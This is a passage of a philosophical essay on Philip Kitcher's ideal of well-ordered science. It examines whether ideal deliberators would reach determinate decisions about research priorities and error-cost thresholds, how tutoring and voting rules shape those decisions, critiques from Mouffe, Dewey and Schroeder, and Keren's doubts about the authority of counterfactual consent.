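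On a procedural reading, nobody needs to know what the ideal deliberators would decide, because no correct answer exists independently of the procedure. The threshold that people reach by a good enough procedure is the right one for them to use, much as the winner of a fair election is the right person to govern. But Kitcher concedes that nobody could hold the ideal deliberation and that an imitation might go badly. These concessions are much more serious if the ideal is a procedure rather than an answer, because people can then only imitate it. An agency that wants to do so has to decide how closely its deliberation must resemble Kitcher's conversation before the resulting threshold deserves to be followed.

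## Whether the deliberation has a single answer

There may be no single decision that ideal deliberators would reach. The argument that nobody can know what they would decide assumes that there is one. If someone asks which card you would have drawn yesterday had you taken one at random from a shuffled pack, you cannot say. Studying the pack would not help, because supposing that you drew at random does not settle which card you would have drawn. If the pack had contained only hearts, you could at least say that you would have drawn a heart. Kitcher's definition also starts from a supposition, and it might leave the deliberators' choice just as open.

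Better information about people's preferences could help us find the deliberation's answer only if it has one. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Yonatan Shemmer (2011) discusses theories that define a person's good as whatever would emerge from some ideal procedure. These theories offer no independent description of the good, so if the procedure has no determinate outcome, they give no account of the good. In a footnote, Shemmer makes one exception, saying that a theory need not choose between several things that would each be good for someone. Kitcher can use the same exception if his deliberators would all regard either of two agendas as fair, since a society could then adopt either one. He cannot use it if they might adopt one and reject the other, with the choice depending on how the conversation happened to go.

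### Rival principles for medical research

Kitcher's most definite prediction about the deliberators concerns medicine. He expects them to adopt what Reiss and Kitcher (2009), in *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science*, call the *fair-share principle*: the world's research resources should be divided among diseases in proportion to the human suffering each causes. They treat following this principle as a necessary condition of well-ordered science. The principle sets aside *tractability*, meaning how likely research on a disease is to succeed and at what cost, but Kitcher thinks tractability deserves serious consideration too.

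Larroulet Philippi describes three other principles that the deliberators might adopt. They might give priority to diseases that affect the worst off, even if other diseases cause more suffering in total. They might spend equally on each disease, because which disease a person has is morally arbitrary. Or they might spend more on the less tractable of two diseases, so that patients with either one can expect equal results. He points out that many societies already recognise an equal claim to certain fundamental goods, including health, whatever it costs to provide them to particular groups.

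Suppose a funder has 100 units to divide between two diseases. Disease A causes 60 per cent of the suffering. Disease B causes the other 40 per cent, mostly among the poor, and each step of progress against it costs three times as much. The fair-share principle gives B 40 units, and equalising effort gives it 50. Equalising expected results gives it 75, because 75 units buy as much progress against B as the other 25 buy against A. Giving priority to the worst off raises B's share above 40, by an amount that depends on how strong the priority is. A funder who starts from fair shares and adjusts for tractability gives B less than 40.

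The deliberators might also refuse to divide the money by disease. Wang (2025), in *On the unfairness of the fair-share principle for health research*, objects that the principle relies on estimates that consider only the proximal causes of ill health, and so disregards social determinants of health and the public health research that often addresses them. Deliberators who agreed with Wang might move some of the 100 units from both diseases to a study of, say, damp housing. Equal effort and equal results also disregard these determinants and this research if funders apply them disease by disease.

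Mutual engagement forbids the deliberators to ignore patients with either disease, but someone who takes both groups seriously could still defend any of these divisions. A supporter of fair shares can say that she counts everyone's suffering equally, and a supporter of equal results can say that he gives every patient the same prospect of a treatment. Larroulet Philippi complains that Kitcher overlooked some conceptions of justice and, further, that nobody can tell from Kitcher's description of the deliberators which conception they would choose.

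This does not show that there is no answer. The deliberators represent real people, who already have opinions about fairness, and tutoring and conversation might lead the deliberators to agree on a single principle. A philosopher could not work out which principle from the rules of the conversation alone, but the rules and the facts about people might together determine it. Kitcher's prediction about fair shares would then be a guess at a definite answer. This defence succeeds only if the facts about people determine both what each person would want after tutoring and how the group would combine what its members want.

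The rival principles also agree about some cases. In the example, giving disease B only 10 units would violate all four. Keren similarly thinks that no plausible version of egalitarianism could justify the neglect of certain diseases of the poor, although people disagree about which version is correct. Kitcher's criticism of present-day medical research can therefore convince readers who reject the fair-share principle. The agreement would weaken if tractability counted for a great deal, because a disease on which research had almost no chance of success might deserve only 10 units.

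### Whether tutoring leads to one set of preferences

Philosophers of well-being have debated a similar question about a single person. On the simplest desire-based theory, whatever a person wants is good for her. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but does not know that they are incompatible. *Full-information accounts* try to avoid this problem by basing a person's good on what she would want if she fully understood the lives open to her. Kitcher's tutored preferences resemble what such a person would want, though they concern research rather than whole lives.

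In an earlier paper, *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) called this approach "unworkable". One of his premises is that a person can learn some things about a life only by living it. *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of his argument by the LessWrong contributor gwern, considers two ways a fully informed person might gain this knowledge. She might live the lives one after another and remember them all. But her memories would then change how she experienced the later lives, since someone who has already been a concert pianist cannot find out what it is like never to have played. Or she might forget each life before starting the next. She could then experience each as it really is, but she might judge the lives differently from within each one and would need some way of combining those judgments.

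*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) begins with choices between a secular and a religious life, or between a life in the arts and one in business. Each choice would turn the chooser into a different person with different values. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, gives the example of a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. To appreciate either life fully, one normally has to be a certain sort of person already. Anyone able to appreciate both would be too changeable to have a settled personality from which to prefer one. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that an adviser who could appreciate both and still prefer one is very hard to imagine, but not that such an adviser is impossible.

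Rosati also argues that what is good for a person must connect with what she cares about. Someone without empathy may be unmoved by the advice of an informed version of herself who has acquired empathy. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* by including personal ideals among a person's motivations. On that view, a callous person has some reason to listen if she wishes she were kinder, but the reply would not help with someone who has no such wish.

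Kitcher's best defence is that he does not require full information. As Norlin notes, Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts that require a person to know everything about her options, and an account that required only what she can know might escape them. Kitcher asks deliberators for a "wide understanding" of the lines of research and of how the results would affect others, which does not require living as a malaria patient and then as an astronomer. Setting an error-cost ratio would require even less understanding, so the objection that such a deliberator could not exist has little force against Kitcher.

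If deliberators cannot learn everything, however, somebody has to decide what they will learn and in what order. One tutor might begin with patients who died because a regulator approved a drug too early, and another with patients who died while a useful drug awaited approval, before both present the same statistics. A deliberator might leave the first course thinking a missed danger 40 times as bad as a false alarm, and the second thinking it 8 times as bad. Her threshold for rejecting a drug would be 0.024 in the first case and 0.111 in the second, so she would reject a drug with a 0.06 probability of being dangerous after the first course but approve it after the second.

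Research on surveys makes this possibility hard to dismiss. Schwarz and Strack (1999) argue in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being* that people asked how satisfied they are with their lives form a judgment on the spot from whatever information is accessible, rather than consulting a stable inner state, and that the context strongly affects the result. But such reports differ greatly from the preferences of someone who has studied a question at length and discussed it with others. Kitcher's deliberators would have time to notice that the order of their lessons had influenced them, and could try to correct for it.

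Correcting mistakes would not be enough if two people could respond differently to the same facts without either making a mistake. Shemmer imagines that a person's fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but does not require. Another informed version of the same person might know just as much and reason just as well, yet remain unconverted. To prevent this, Shemmer considers counting only the desires that the informed self could justify to the actual self, in most cases by appeal to goals the actual self already has. He thinks this restriction makes the account determinate but excludes too much. For example, an informed self who has come to love vanilla ice cream could not justify that preference to someone who has tasted only chocolate.

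Kitcher builds a similar restriction into tutoring. His deliberators learn how research bears on goals they already had, so someone who comes to favour sanitation over a new treatment has changed her preference without changing her goal. The order in which she hears the facts should matter little, because there is usually a correct answer about which means works better. This reply works well for many choices about research, but less well for error costs. If a deliberator had no definite ratio before the tutoring, facts about means to her goals will not give her one.

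Kitcher also cannot say that the best order of learning is the one leading to the correct ratio, because he defines the correct ratio by what the deliberators would choose. A comment posted beneath *Against utilitarianism* quotes David Enoch's analogy for this problem. We have a reason to keep a watch's batteries charged because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, every reading would be right. In 2001 Kitcher allowed for a stronger standard if some values turned out to be objectively correct, but he did not rely on there being any. We also cannot settle the matter by asking the deliberator which order she prefers if her answer depends on the order in which she has learned. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes the same circularity for well-being, where we cannot use a preference to break the tie without first deciding which preference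 to use.

Another commenter on the reconstruction suggests, more modestly, that an account of a person's good need not rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of baldness need not classify every head. If some of a person's informed selves recommend one life and some another, the lives may be incomparable. In the case of the two tutors, this means the deliberator's ratio is no more exact than "between 8 and 40". She judges a drug dangerous if the probability of danger is above 0.111 and safe if it is below 0.024. Between those figures, her tutored preferences do not determine a verdict.

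### Combining three error-cost ratios

Suppose tutoring works perfectly and gives each deliberator a single, stable ratio. Ruth regards the two kinds of error as equally bad, so her ratio is 1. Samir's is 10 and Tove's is 1,000. By the formula 1/(1 + r), their thresholds are 0.5, 0.091 and 0.001. They understand one another's reasons and still differ, but they need a common threshold. They could choose one in several ways, and must then use it to judge a system with a 0.06 probability of being dangerous.

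| Rule | Common ratio | Threshold | Verdict at 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the median ratio | 10 | 0.091 | Safe |
| Take the geometric mean of the ratios (the cube root of their product) | 21.5 | 0.044 | Dangerous |
| Take the arithmetic mean of the ratios | 337 | 0.003 | Dangerous |
| Average the three thresholds | 4.1 | 0.197 | Safe |

The three deliberators agree about the evidence, and each is sure about the costs, yet the verdict depends on the rule. If Kitcher's ideal does not include a rule, there is no fact about which verdict they would endorse.

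The arithmetic mean looks like the easiest rule to eliminate, because its result depends on which cost we put on top of the fraction. If we divide the cost of a false alarm by the cost of a missed danger, instead of the reverse, the three ratios become 1, 0.1 and 0.001. Their mean is 0.367, which gives a threshold of 0.27 and the verdict "safe". The other rules give the same threshold either way, but they still disagree with one another at 0.06.

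The choice between averages also involves an ethical assumption. Averaging the original ratios amounts to adding up the three people's expected losses as if a false alarm were equally bad for each of them. Tove's fear of a missed danger then outweighs everything else. Averaging the inverted ratios amounts to assuming that a missed danger is equally bad for each of them. Averaging the thresholds amounts to giving each person the same total amount of concern to divide between the two errors. To choose among these rules, the deliberators would have to compare harms to different people. Kitcher had no solution to that problem, and Keren reads his appeal to democratic procedure as an attempt to avoid it.

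Kitcher can answer that the deliberators vote when they cannot agree, and voting works unusually well for a single number. If each deliberator prefers ratios nearer to his or her own, the median, 10, wins every two-way vote. Samir and Tove vote for it against anything lower, and Ruth and Samir vote for it against anything higher. The odd results that worried Kitcher when he cited Arrow's theorem therefore do not occur here. If the three vote directly on the system, they reach the same verdict, since Ruth and Samir both judge it safe at 0.06.

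This result depends on voting on the ratios two at a time, whereas Kitcher specifies only that there should be a vote. If all three ratios appear on one ballot and the deliberators each vote for their own, the result is a tie. The median also doesn't reflect how far apart people are. If Tove's ratio rose from 1,000 to a million, the median would still be 10. Tove could reasonably complain that this ignores the strength of her wishes, which Kitcher wanted the deliberators to consider. If Ruth and Samir take her seriously, they might agree to another rule.

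They might also become more flexible as they listen to one another. Suppose Ruth comes to accept any ratio up to 20 as fair, Samir any from 5 to 50, and Tove any from 15 upwards. All three then accept ratios from 15 to 20. The verdict at 0.06 is still open, because it changes from safe to dangerous when the ratio passes 15.7. But this is the harmless kind of openness that Shemmer allows, since all three would regard either verdict as fair. They could reasonably choose by a vote or even a coin toss.

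For some systems the deliberators need no rule. If the probability of danger is above 0.5, all three judge the system dangerous on their original ratios, and if it is below 0.001, all three judge it safe. Any rule that produces a ratio between the lowest and the highest will give the same verdict. An observer who knows only that the deliberators' ratio lies within some range would make the same calculation, but here it applies even if they have no common ratio. As with the pack that contains only hearts, one question has a definite answer while others remain open.

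This partial agreement is less useful when some members of the group hold extreme ratios. Ruth, Samir and Tove disagree about every system whose probability of danger lies between 0.001 and 0.5, and many difficult cases will fall in that range. If Ruth moved to a ratio of 4 after hearing from people whom a failure would injure, and Tove moved to 99 after hearing from people who would lose by a false alarm, they would disagree only about systems between 0.01 and 0.2. Further tests could also move a system's probability out of the disputed range. But Kitcher's 2011 conversation includes all of humanity, present and future, so someone's ratio will almost certainly be extreme. The participants would then agree unanimously on very few cases, unless mutual engagement excluded ratios that people could not defend to those who would bear the harm.

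### Voting on reasons and voting on verdicts

Majority voting raises a further problem, because a majority can accept each reason for a verdict while a majority still rejects the verdict. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. In *Science and Informed, Counterfactual, Democratic Consent* (2015), Keren illustrates it with three people who each hold consistent judgments. His example uses letters in place of propositions, but the same pattern could arise in a decision about safety.

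| | The hazard is real | If it is real, the safeguards fail | So judge the system dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

B thinks the safeguards will hold, and C thinks the hazard isn't real. Both therefore judge the system safe, and if the group votes on the verdict, they win by two to one. But two of the three members think the hazard is real, and two think the safeguards would fail if it were. If the group votes on each reason and draws the conclusion that follows, it judges the system dangerous. Keren adds in a note that the problem affects every method of combining judgments that satisfies certain minimal conditions, so the group cannot avoid it just by replacing majority vote with another method. He argues from this case that a majority's decision may not reflect the majority's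 principles, which he thinks weakens the authority of an imagined vote.

Kitcher might reply that both reasons in this example are matters of fact, which his deliberators would leave to experts. But experts can disagree in the same pattern, and so can people discussing values. Suppose the first proposition is that harm to later generations counts as much as harm to people now alive, and the second is that, if it does, a missed danger is at least 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Each proposition could win a majority even though most members of the group reject a ratio of 20 or more. The group's ratio would then depend on whether its members voted on these ethical principles or directly on the ratio.

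Probabilities make the problem about facts less severe. Suppose the three members have agreed on a threshold of 0.2. A puts the probability that the hazard is real at 0.9, and the probability that the safeguards would fail if it were at 0.9, which makes the probability of danger 0.81. B's figures are 0.9 and 0.1, and C's are 0.1 and 0.9, so each of them puts the probability of danger at 0.09. In a vote the system still passes by two to one. But the average of their three final probabilities is 0.33, and if they instead average their answers to each question and multiply the two averages, they get 0.40. The system fails by either method, and the two methods would disagree only if the threshold lay between 0.33 and 0.40. Both differ from the vote because they take account of how confident A is.

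Kitcher's requirement of ideal transparency gives the deliberators some grounds for voting on the reasons first. An agency that cleared the system by a vote on the verdict would have trouble explaining its decision, since the majority's published views about the hazard and the safeguards would imply that the system was dangerous. But someone would have to divide the question into separate reasons before the vote. In a technical case, perhaps only the experts can do that, and the way they divide it could determine the verdict even if they cast no votes.

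## Whether tutoring favours experts over the public

Experts do not vote in Kitcher's ideal deliberation, but they tutor the people who do. The charge of elitism combines three claims. The first is that tutors pass on their own values to the deliberators as if they were information. The second is that the standards of good deliberation favour people who already argue as experts do. The third is that Kitcher would let a small group decide for everyone, provided it decided as the ideal deliberators would have.

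Kitcher thinks leaving people untutored would be worse. He warns of "holding inquiry hostage to capricious and irrational desires", in a passage that King, Morgan-Olsen and Wong quote in *Identifying Difference, Engaging Dissent*. Mattarollo (2022), in *¿Tomando seriamente a Dewey?*, gives another reason for Kitcher's distrust of uninformed preferences: people with a private interest in the research can easily manipulate them. An elite may therefore end up making the decision even when untutored people vote.

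Uninformed voters can also do a good deal of harm without being manipulated. Suppose a drug would kill 40 people if it were dangerous, and 10 patients would die untreated if it were harmless but withheld. If every death counts equally, r is 4 and the threshold is 0.2. Voters who have heard a lot about the drug and little about the disease may believe that withholding it would lead to only one death. They will then set r at 40, which lowers the threshold to about 0.024, so they will reject the drug if the probability of danger is 0.05. Rejecting it leads to 9.5 expected deaths (0.95 × 10), and approving it leads to 2 (0.05 × 40). The voters do not know about the 7.5 extra deaths, so their choice does not show that they think caution is worth that many lives. Some of the patients may also be too young to vote.

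### Values in the tutors' facts

Kitcher recognises no experts on values, but this protects the public only if tutors can pass on the facts without also passing on their own values. There is reason to doubt that they can in Kitcher's own view, reported by Brown, that factual claims and value judgments develop together during inquiry. If so, a tutor who reports research results also passes on earlier judgments about what was worth measuring.

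Schroeder (2022) gives examples of such judgments in *The Limits of Democratizing Science*. Researchers who study schools may measure only literacy and numeracy, or they may include social and emotional development. They may classify schools in a way that shows differences among the good ones but hides differences among the bad ones. Economists must decide how many hours of work a week make someone employed. Citizens who rely on a school study to learn which schools do well may hear nothing false, yet other measures would have given them a different list.

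The tutors also draw up the options. With the correct figures and a 0.05 probability that the same drug is dangerous, deliberators with a ratio of 4 will approve it if the only alternative is to reject it. But a tutor might mention that doctors could give it only to patients they monitor closely. Under this option, 10 lives would be lost if the drug is dangerous and one if it is harmless, so the expected loss is 1.45 lives (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1). The deliberators will prefer this to approval, although neither their values nor the evidence has changed. A tutor who leaves the option out because monitoring seems too much trouble has made a value judgment for them.

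King and colleagues describe a related problem they call *misidentified dissent*. It arises when a deliberation starts from a stark contrast between positions and nobody has asked what kind of disagreement underlies them. Some residents who oppose a chemical plant, for instance, may doubt the toxicity data or distrust the company. Others may accept the data and trust the company but object to bearing all the risk. A tutor who introduces them all as people who reject the science will offer them more data, which does not address the last group's objection.

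Kitcher's rule against experts with a personal stake would exclude a company that supplies the facts about its own drug or AI system. But neither this rule nor his record of expert disagreement does much to limit the influence of a tutor's values when those values come from professional training and the tutor's colleagues all share them.

Kitcher's 2011 proposal for citizen representatives goes further. Hilligardt and Wilholt, in *Science and Democracy*, describe it as his way of approaching the ideal in practice. The representatives come from diverse segments of different societies. They learn the basics of how research works, and scientists then let them go "behind the scenes". A representative who sees researchers settle on an outcome measure can ask why they rejected another, which is hard to do from the published results.

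But the scientists still choose what to show the representatives, and Mattarollo complains that Kitcher does not explain who would instruct the deliberators or how. Nor does he say which features, such as class, politics, gender or place, should determine who deliberates. The representatives may also come to see research much as the scientists guiding them do. We could not tell from this change alone whether they had learned from the scientists, as Kitcher could argue, or been captured by them, as a critic could.

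Tutors who disagree would be a better safeguard. Citizens can hear from such tutors only if somebody has funded more than one kind of research, and Hilligardt and Wilholt give this as a democratic reason for pluralism in science. Rival approaches make mutual criticism easier and give people with very different values the knowledge they need to take part in public debate.

In *Feyerabend's well-ordered science*, Jamie Shaw (2018) builds a pluralist alternative to well-ordered science, starting from Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher best known for denying that science has a fixed method. Feyerabend defended *proliferation*, the development of alternatives to accepted theories, and *tenacity*, persistence with a theory that has run into difficulties. Without limits, funders following these principles would pay for everything indefinitely. Shaw finds the limits in the work of C. S. Peirce, who treated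 choosing which theory to pursue as partly an economic problem. Shaw's thesis, *A Pluralism Worth Having*, also considers what this approach implies for peer review as a way of judging whether a proposal will succeed.

A funder who followed Shaw would not need to know what ideal deliberators want, and no single group of experts could easily end a line of research by calling it hopeless. But someone would still have to judge what a possible discovery is worth before comparing it with its cost. Pluralism also helps less when a single decision is needed, because a funder can support both the researchers who suspect a drug and those who trust it, but a regulator has to decide whether patients may take it.

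### Who counts as a good deliberator

The ideal conversation in Kitcher's 2011 account includes every human being, but as they would be if they were informed and mutually engaged. A person who would never agree to give other people's wishes equal weight with her own is therefore included only as a version of herself who no longer holds that view.

Kitcher himself uses Darwin's opponents as an example of people whose values could not survive the conversation. Longino reaches a similar result by a different argument. As King and colleagues report her account, creationists make salvation the principle of their inquiry, which insulates their claims from other people's criticism, so those claims do not count as scientific knowledge.

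The political theorist Chantal Mouffe objects to this way of settling disputes. On her *agonistic* view of democracy, people and groups need conflict to form and sustain their identities, and institutions should give it an outlet. Liberal theorists also allow for conflict, but they separate questions on which reasonable people may differ, such as religion, from questions on which every rational person should agree. As Hilligardt and Wilholt explain, Mouffe thinks this line is untenable and covertly excludes people, because those who accept it can dismiss everyone else as irrational. She grants that a democracy needs some shared principles but expects people always to interpret them differently. They can agree not to debate an issue, but only for a time. She would object that Kitcher wins his argument with the creationist by deciding in advance what sort of person may speak for the creationist.

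Kitcher has a good answer when the dispute is about facts. Hilligardt and Wilholt themselves question whether it is wise to remove every limit on debates about science when strategic misinformation is so common. They also cite Stephen John's argument that a fruitful dispute over climate policy requires some common ground, such as agreement that the climate is changing at all. A manufacturer that pays people to spread doubt about the harm its product does would benefit from a rule that no factual question is ever closed.

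The error-cost ratio, however, is a value judgment, and here Kitcher could concede much of what Mouffe wants. An agency needs some ratio to reach a verdict today, but it can publish the ratios that dissenters prefer next to its own and reopen the question every year. Kitcher already lets deliberators vote when they cannot agree, so he does not need those who lose the vote to admit they were wrong.

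Hilligardt and Wilholt raise a different worry, drawing on Iris Marion Young. If rationality and expertise are the common ground of a debate, groups with more training in that kind of argument have an advantage. A farmer may have noticed over forty years that fish die after each spraying season, but have no answer when a consultant asks about his sample size. Mutual engagement would require the consultant to care about the farmer's wishes, but not necessarily to recognise his observations as evidence. A course in statistics might help the farmer, but he would still have to argue in the consultant's terms to get a hearing.

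A uniform standard of evidence can disadvantage people in a similar way. Hilligardt and Wilholt report that Ahmad Elabbar criticises the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for applying the same evidential standards to every region. Researchers have collected far less climate data in the global South than in the North, so a standard that looks impartial may exclude more of the projections that people in the South need. Elabbar argues that justice can warrant different standards for different regions. Withholding a true warning does more harm where people have few other warnings to go by.

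Critics also object that Kitcher expects tutoring to produce independent judgment, when people form their opinions largely as members of groups. Hilligardt and Wilholt note that in the United States almost all liberal Democrats believe that global warming is real, but fewer than half of conservative Republicans do. Group membership also shapes the opinions of well-informed and politically active people. Some philosophers have concluded that scientists should use persuasion, marketing and open advocacy to ensure that decision-makers consider scientific knowledge. That would give experts much more influence than Kitcher's tutors have. Critics who object to tutoring because citizens are not independent may therefore end up with a more elitist proposal than his.

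Minorities have a further reason to distrust deliberation that officials call both scientific and democratic. *Democratic Values Do Not Secure Trust* (2023) gives the example of the National Bison Range in Montana. The American Bison Society asked Morton Elrod, a biologist, to find land for a refuge. He chose part of the Flathead Reservation, which belonged to the Confederated Salish and Kootenai Tribes, and the government took the land and founded the range in 1908. Government ecologists did the assessments, and the federal wildlife service made decisions in consultation with the public. But the tribes had no part in managing the herd, and the refuge did not allow their members to work there.

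According to oral accounts, tribal elders in the 1870s sent a man called Little Falcon Robe to bring orphaned bison calves across the Continental Divide to the reservation. Their descendants grew into a free-roaming herd of about 300, which the government shipped to Canada. Later proposals to let the tribes manage the refuge drew explicitly racist public comments, and the tribes regained a role only through a law signed in 2020. The paper argues that people with such a history may believe what scientists tell them about bison and still have good reason to doubt that the scientists' recommendations serve their interests.

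The paper criticises the view that scientists should rely on the public's values. The case is not a counterexample to Kitcher's ideal, because mutually engaged deliberators would hardly have shut the tribes out of a refuge on their own reservation. But it suggests how tutoring might have gone in 1908. Experts would probably have taught citizens that bison belong behind a fence, apart from people, and presented this Western view of nature as knowledge about conservation. William Hornaday, a founding member of the Bison Society, once displayed a Congolese man in the primate house of the Bronx Zoo. When critics accused him of racism, he claimed that he was simply being scientific.

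### Whether a small group may decide

Kitcher rejects both *external elitism*, in which scientists and their funders decide, and *internal elitism*, in which specialists decide alone. But if a small group reliably reached the decisions that ideal deliberators would reach, it is not clear how he could object. Matthew Brown thinks Kitcher seems happy to accept elitism in that case. On Brown's reading, John Dewey, the American pragmatist whose account of democracy Kitcher claims to follow, would prefer that the public actually take part, even if the results differed considerably from the ideal ones.

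Mattarollo develops this Deweyan criticism. In 2011 Kitcher took up Dewey's description of democracy as shared and communicated experience, to get beyond the idea that democracy consists of votes and elections. Mattarollo objects that Kitcher still kept the ideal deliberators of 2001, so the sharing and communicating are imaginary. He draws on a 2004 review by a different Brown, Mark Brown, who found Kitcher more interested in what a government can do for the public than in what the public can do through its government. Mark Brown argued that citizens in a real deliberation learn things together that an imagined one cannot teach them, and come to see politics as something they have to do themselves.

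A disagreement about means and ends underlies this criticism. Kitcher holds that philosophers can describe the end and leave others to look for the means. Dewey denied that people can fix their ends before they consider the means, because they find out what they want partly by trying to get it. If a town sets a strict limit on a pollutant and factories begin to close, residents may discover that they value the jobs more or less than they had thought. An imaginary deliberation could take such lessons into account only if somebody already knew what they would be.

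Mattarollo would therefore replace the ideal deliberators with what Dewey called a *public*, a group of people who recognise that some activity indirectly affects them and organise to control it. Scientific research is one such activity, so a public may regulate it and should use scientific knowledge in deciding how. Kitcher fears that too much open discussion will leave some people with pseudo-scientific beliefs, but Dewey expected sustained discussion to reduce ignorance, as long as researchers communicated their results freely.

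In practice the two positions are closer than this makes them sound. Kitcher proposes citizen representatives, and he has good reason to. What affected people say after learning the facts is at least some evidence of what their tutored preferences would be, and an elite that consulted nobody would lack that evidence.

Suppose a committee can predict the deliberators perfectly. It announces an error-cost ratio of 20 for a chemical plant, the same ratio the residents would have reached after six months of meetings. Kitcher could not object to the ratio. A Deweyan could reply that the residents have still lost something, because they have not learned to argue with one another or to organise, and will be no better prepared for the next hazard.

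This is a real loss, but Dewey's publics leave out many of the people whom Kitcher wants to include. Someone who will be born in 2150 cannot recognise today that a decision affects her or organise against it. Residents may also deliberate admirably among themselves and agree to send their waste abroad. Others have to speak for the missing people, and Dewey's definition of a public does not specify who should.

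### When informed citizens hold unjust values

Tutoring may also change people too little, since a person can hold an unjust preference without being mistaken about any fact. Kitcher relies on mutual engagement to remove such preferences, but nobody can guarantee that engagement in a real group.

Schroeder considers what scientists should do in that situation. He assumes that they should normally defer to the public on value judgments, which, according to the abstract of his talk on the same subject, include how to weigh different kinds of error. He then imagines a study of a drug's side effects in which the public tells researchers to accept white patients' reports of pain and to question those of black patients. Some people hold this view because of false beliefs about biology, which education might correct. Schroeder is interested in cases where education would not help and the public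 agrees.

Schroeder rejects two tests for when scientists may overrule the public. The first is how strongly they disagree with it. Like the conscience clauses that excuse religious pharmacists from filling certain prescriptions, this test would protect the scientist, but the black patients are the ones who need protection. It would also only permit her to reject the racist instruction, and he thinks she must reject it.

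The second question is whether the public has made a very serious moral error. Scientists disagree about which errors are serious, so their own values would again shape the results, which is the problem deference was meant to solve. Guidelines from professional societies would make scientists' decisions more consistent, but the values would still be those of scientists. The seriousness of an error also depends partly on its consequences, so a famous laboratory, whose findings more people would act on, might have to reject a value judgment that an obscure one could accept.

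Schroeder's own test depends on the kind of error, not its size. He notices that when political philosophers give examples of what a majority may not decide, they nearly always choose racist or misogynistic policies, though other policies may be just as harmful. One philosopher cites Loving v. Virginia, the 1967 Supreme Court decision that struck down a ban on interracial marriage that most Virginians supported. Schroeder's explanation has four steps.

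1. The public's decisions have authority because democracy treats citizens as equals.
2. Racist and misogynistic values deny that some citizens are equals.
3. So a majority that endorses such values undermines the source of its own authority, and its endorsement carries no weight.
4. So a scientist who rejects these values can remain fully committed to democracy.

The test leaves scientists little power over how errors are weighed. Suppose a panel of citizens treats a missed danger as 50 times as bad as a false alarm when the majority would be injured, but only 5 times as bad when a minority would suffer the same injuries, although false alarms are equally bad for both groups. The probability thresholds for calling a product dangerous are then about 0.02 and 0.17, so a product with a 0.1 probability of being dangerous would count as dangerous if the majority used it and safe if the minority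 did. A scientist should refuse to work with that pair of ratios. But if the panel chose a ratio of 5 for everyone, she would have to accept it, even if she thought it reckless.

In practice the test is harder to apply, because people seldom announce their prejudices. *Democratic Values Do Not Secure Trust* points out that they usually give other reasons, such as public safety or jobs, and that scientists who reject their values will then look undemocratic. A panel might choose a low ratio "to protect employment" in a district where most residents belong to a minority. Explicit ratios help a little, since anyone can ask why the same injury counts for less in one district than in another. But losing jobs may really do more harm in that district, in which case the difference would not prove prejudice.

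The same paper discusses another of Schroeder's proposals, to give extra weight to the values of groups that have suffered exclusion. It objects that he does not say how this would work or why a majority would agree to it. The weight might also have to be very large to change the result. If seven members of a panel want a ratio of 10 and two members from a minority want 100, the median stays at 10 even if each of the two has three votes.

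Whether the test brings elitism back depends mostly on who applies it. Mapping Ignorance's *Too much democracy in democratic science?* (2023), a commentary on Schroeder's paper, objects that he often presents scientists as better than the public at seeing which values conflict with the foundations of democracy. It suggests that the reverse is probably true in many historical cases, and Hornaday would be one example. It says his argument better supports supervision by political or legal experts, though it adds that science policy in Western countries already seems to work that way. A court or an ethics board would still be an elite, but if it kept to Schroeder's test, it could only strike down a choice that counted some people's injuries for less than others'. It could not decide for the public how much worse one kind of error is than another.

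## Whether an imagined agreement has authority

Suppose somebody knew what ideal deliberators would decide, that they could reach only one decision, and that no tutor had slanted it. A person who disliked the decision could still ask why she should go along with it, since nobody actually agreed to it. Heather Douglas raised this doubt in passing, and Keren develops it into an argument in his 2015 paper. He uses the term *counterfactual informed democratic decision* for what the public would decide if it were informed and deliberated. He begins with an analogy with medicine that seems to give a reason for obeying such a decision.

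### The patient who cannot decide

When a patient is unconscious, doctors and relatives usually try to choose what she would have chosen, a rule bioethicists call *substituted judgment*. The philosopher Yujin Nagasawa quotes the bioethicist Dan Brock as saying that American courts have consistently let close relatives decide about life-sustaining treatment in this way since the Quinlan case.

Keren says the rule applies when a patient's own informed decision would have settled the matter if she had made one, she cannot make one now, and somebody can tell what it would have been. Her surrogate should then follow that decision even against her interests. If doctors are certain that an unconscious Jehovah's Witness would have refused a blood transfusion, they should not give him one, however much good it would do him. They turn to his best interests only when they have no decisive evidence of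 what he would have wanted.

A public that cannot follow the science looks rather like this patient. James Fishkin, a political theorist who advocates polling representative samples of citizens after they have learned about an issue, draws this comparison, and Keren thinks it could also motivate Kitcher's ideal. Keren does not rest his case on the difficulty of knowing what the public would decide. In 2013 he doubted that we are good at such predictions, but here he sees no reason in principle why we could know what a patient would decide but not what a community would.

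Keren gives two reasons why the analogy fails even so. First, a patient who refuses blood sacrifices his own interests to his own values, but when a community follows an imagined majority to a less than optimal decision, it sacrifices some people's interests to other people's values. My right to run my own life requires you to respect my decisions about myself, but not my decisions about somebody else. Second, we honour the patient's imagined decision because it expresses his principles, whereas a majority's conclusion, given the discursive dilemma, may contradict principles that most of its members accept.

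The first reason is especially strong for error costs. A man with an error-cost ratio of 2 has a threshold of 0.33, so he would risk his own health by taking an experimental drug with a 0.25 probability of being dangerous. An imagined majority that accepted the same probability of danger from a chemical plant would mostly be risking the health of the people who live beside it.

Keren also points to a difference in the evidence. We normally infer what a patient would have decided from beliefs and values the patient actually holds. To find out what an informed public would decide, we run an experiment that changes people's opinions, and we have no reason to assume that the new opinions express commitments the public already had. In a footnote, Keren adds that beliefs of this kind would be bizarre for a community to have, because its members could not discover them without doing social science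 and would show no tendency to act on them.

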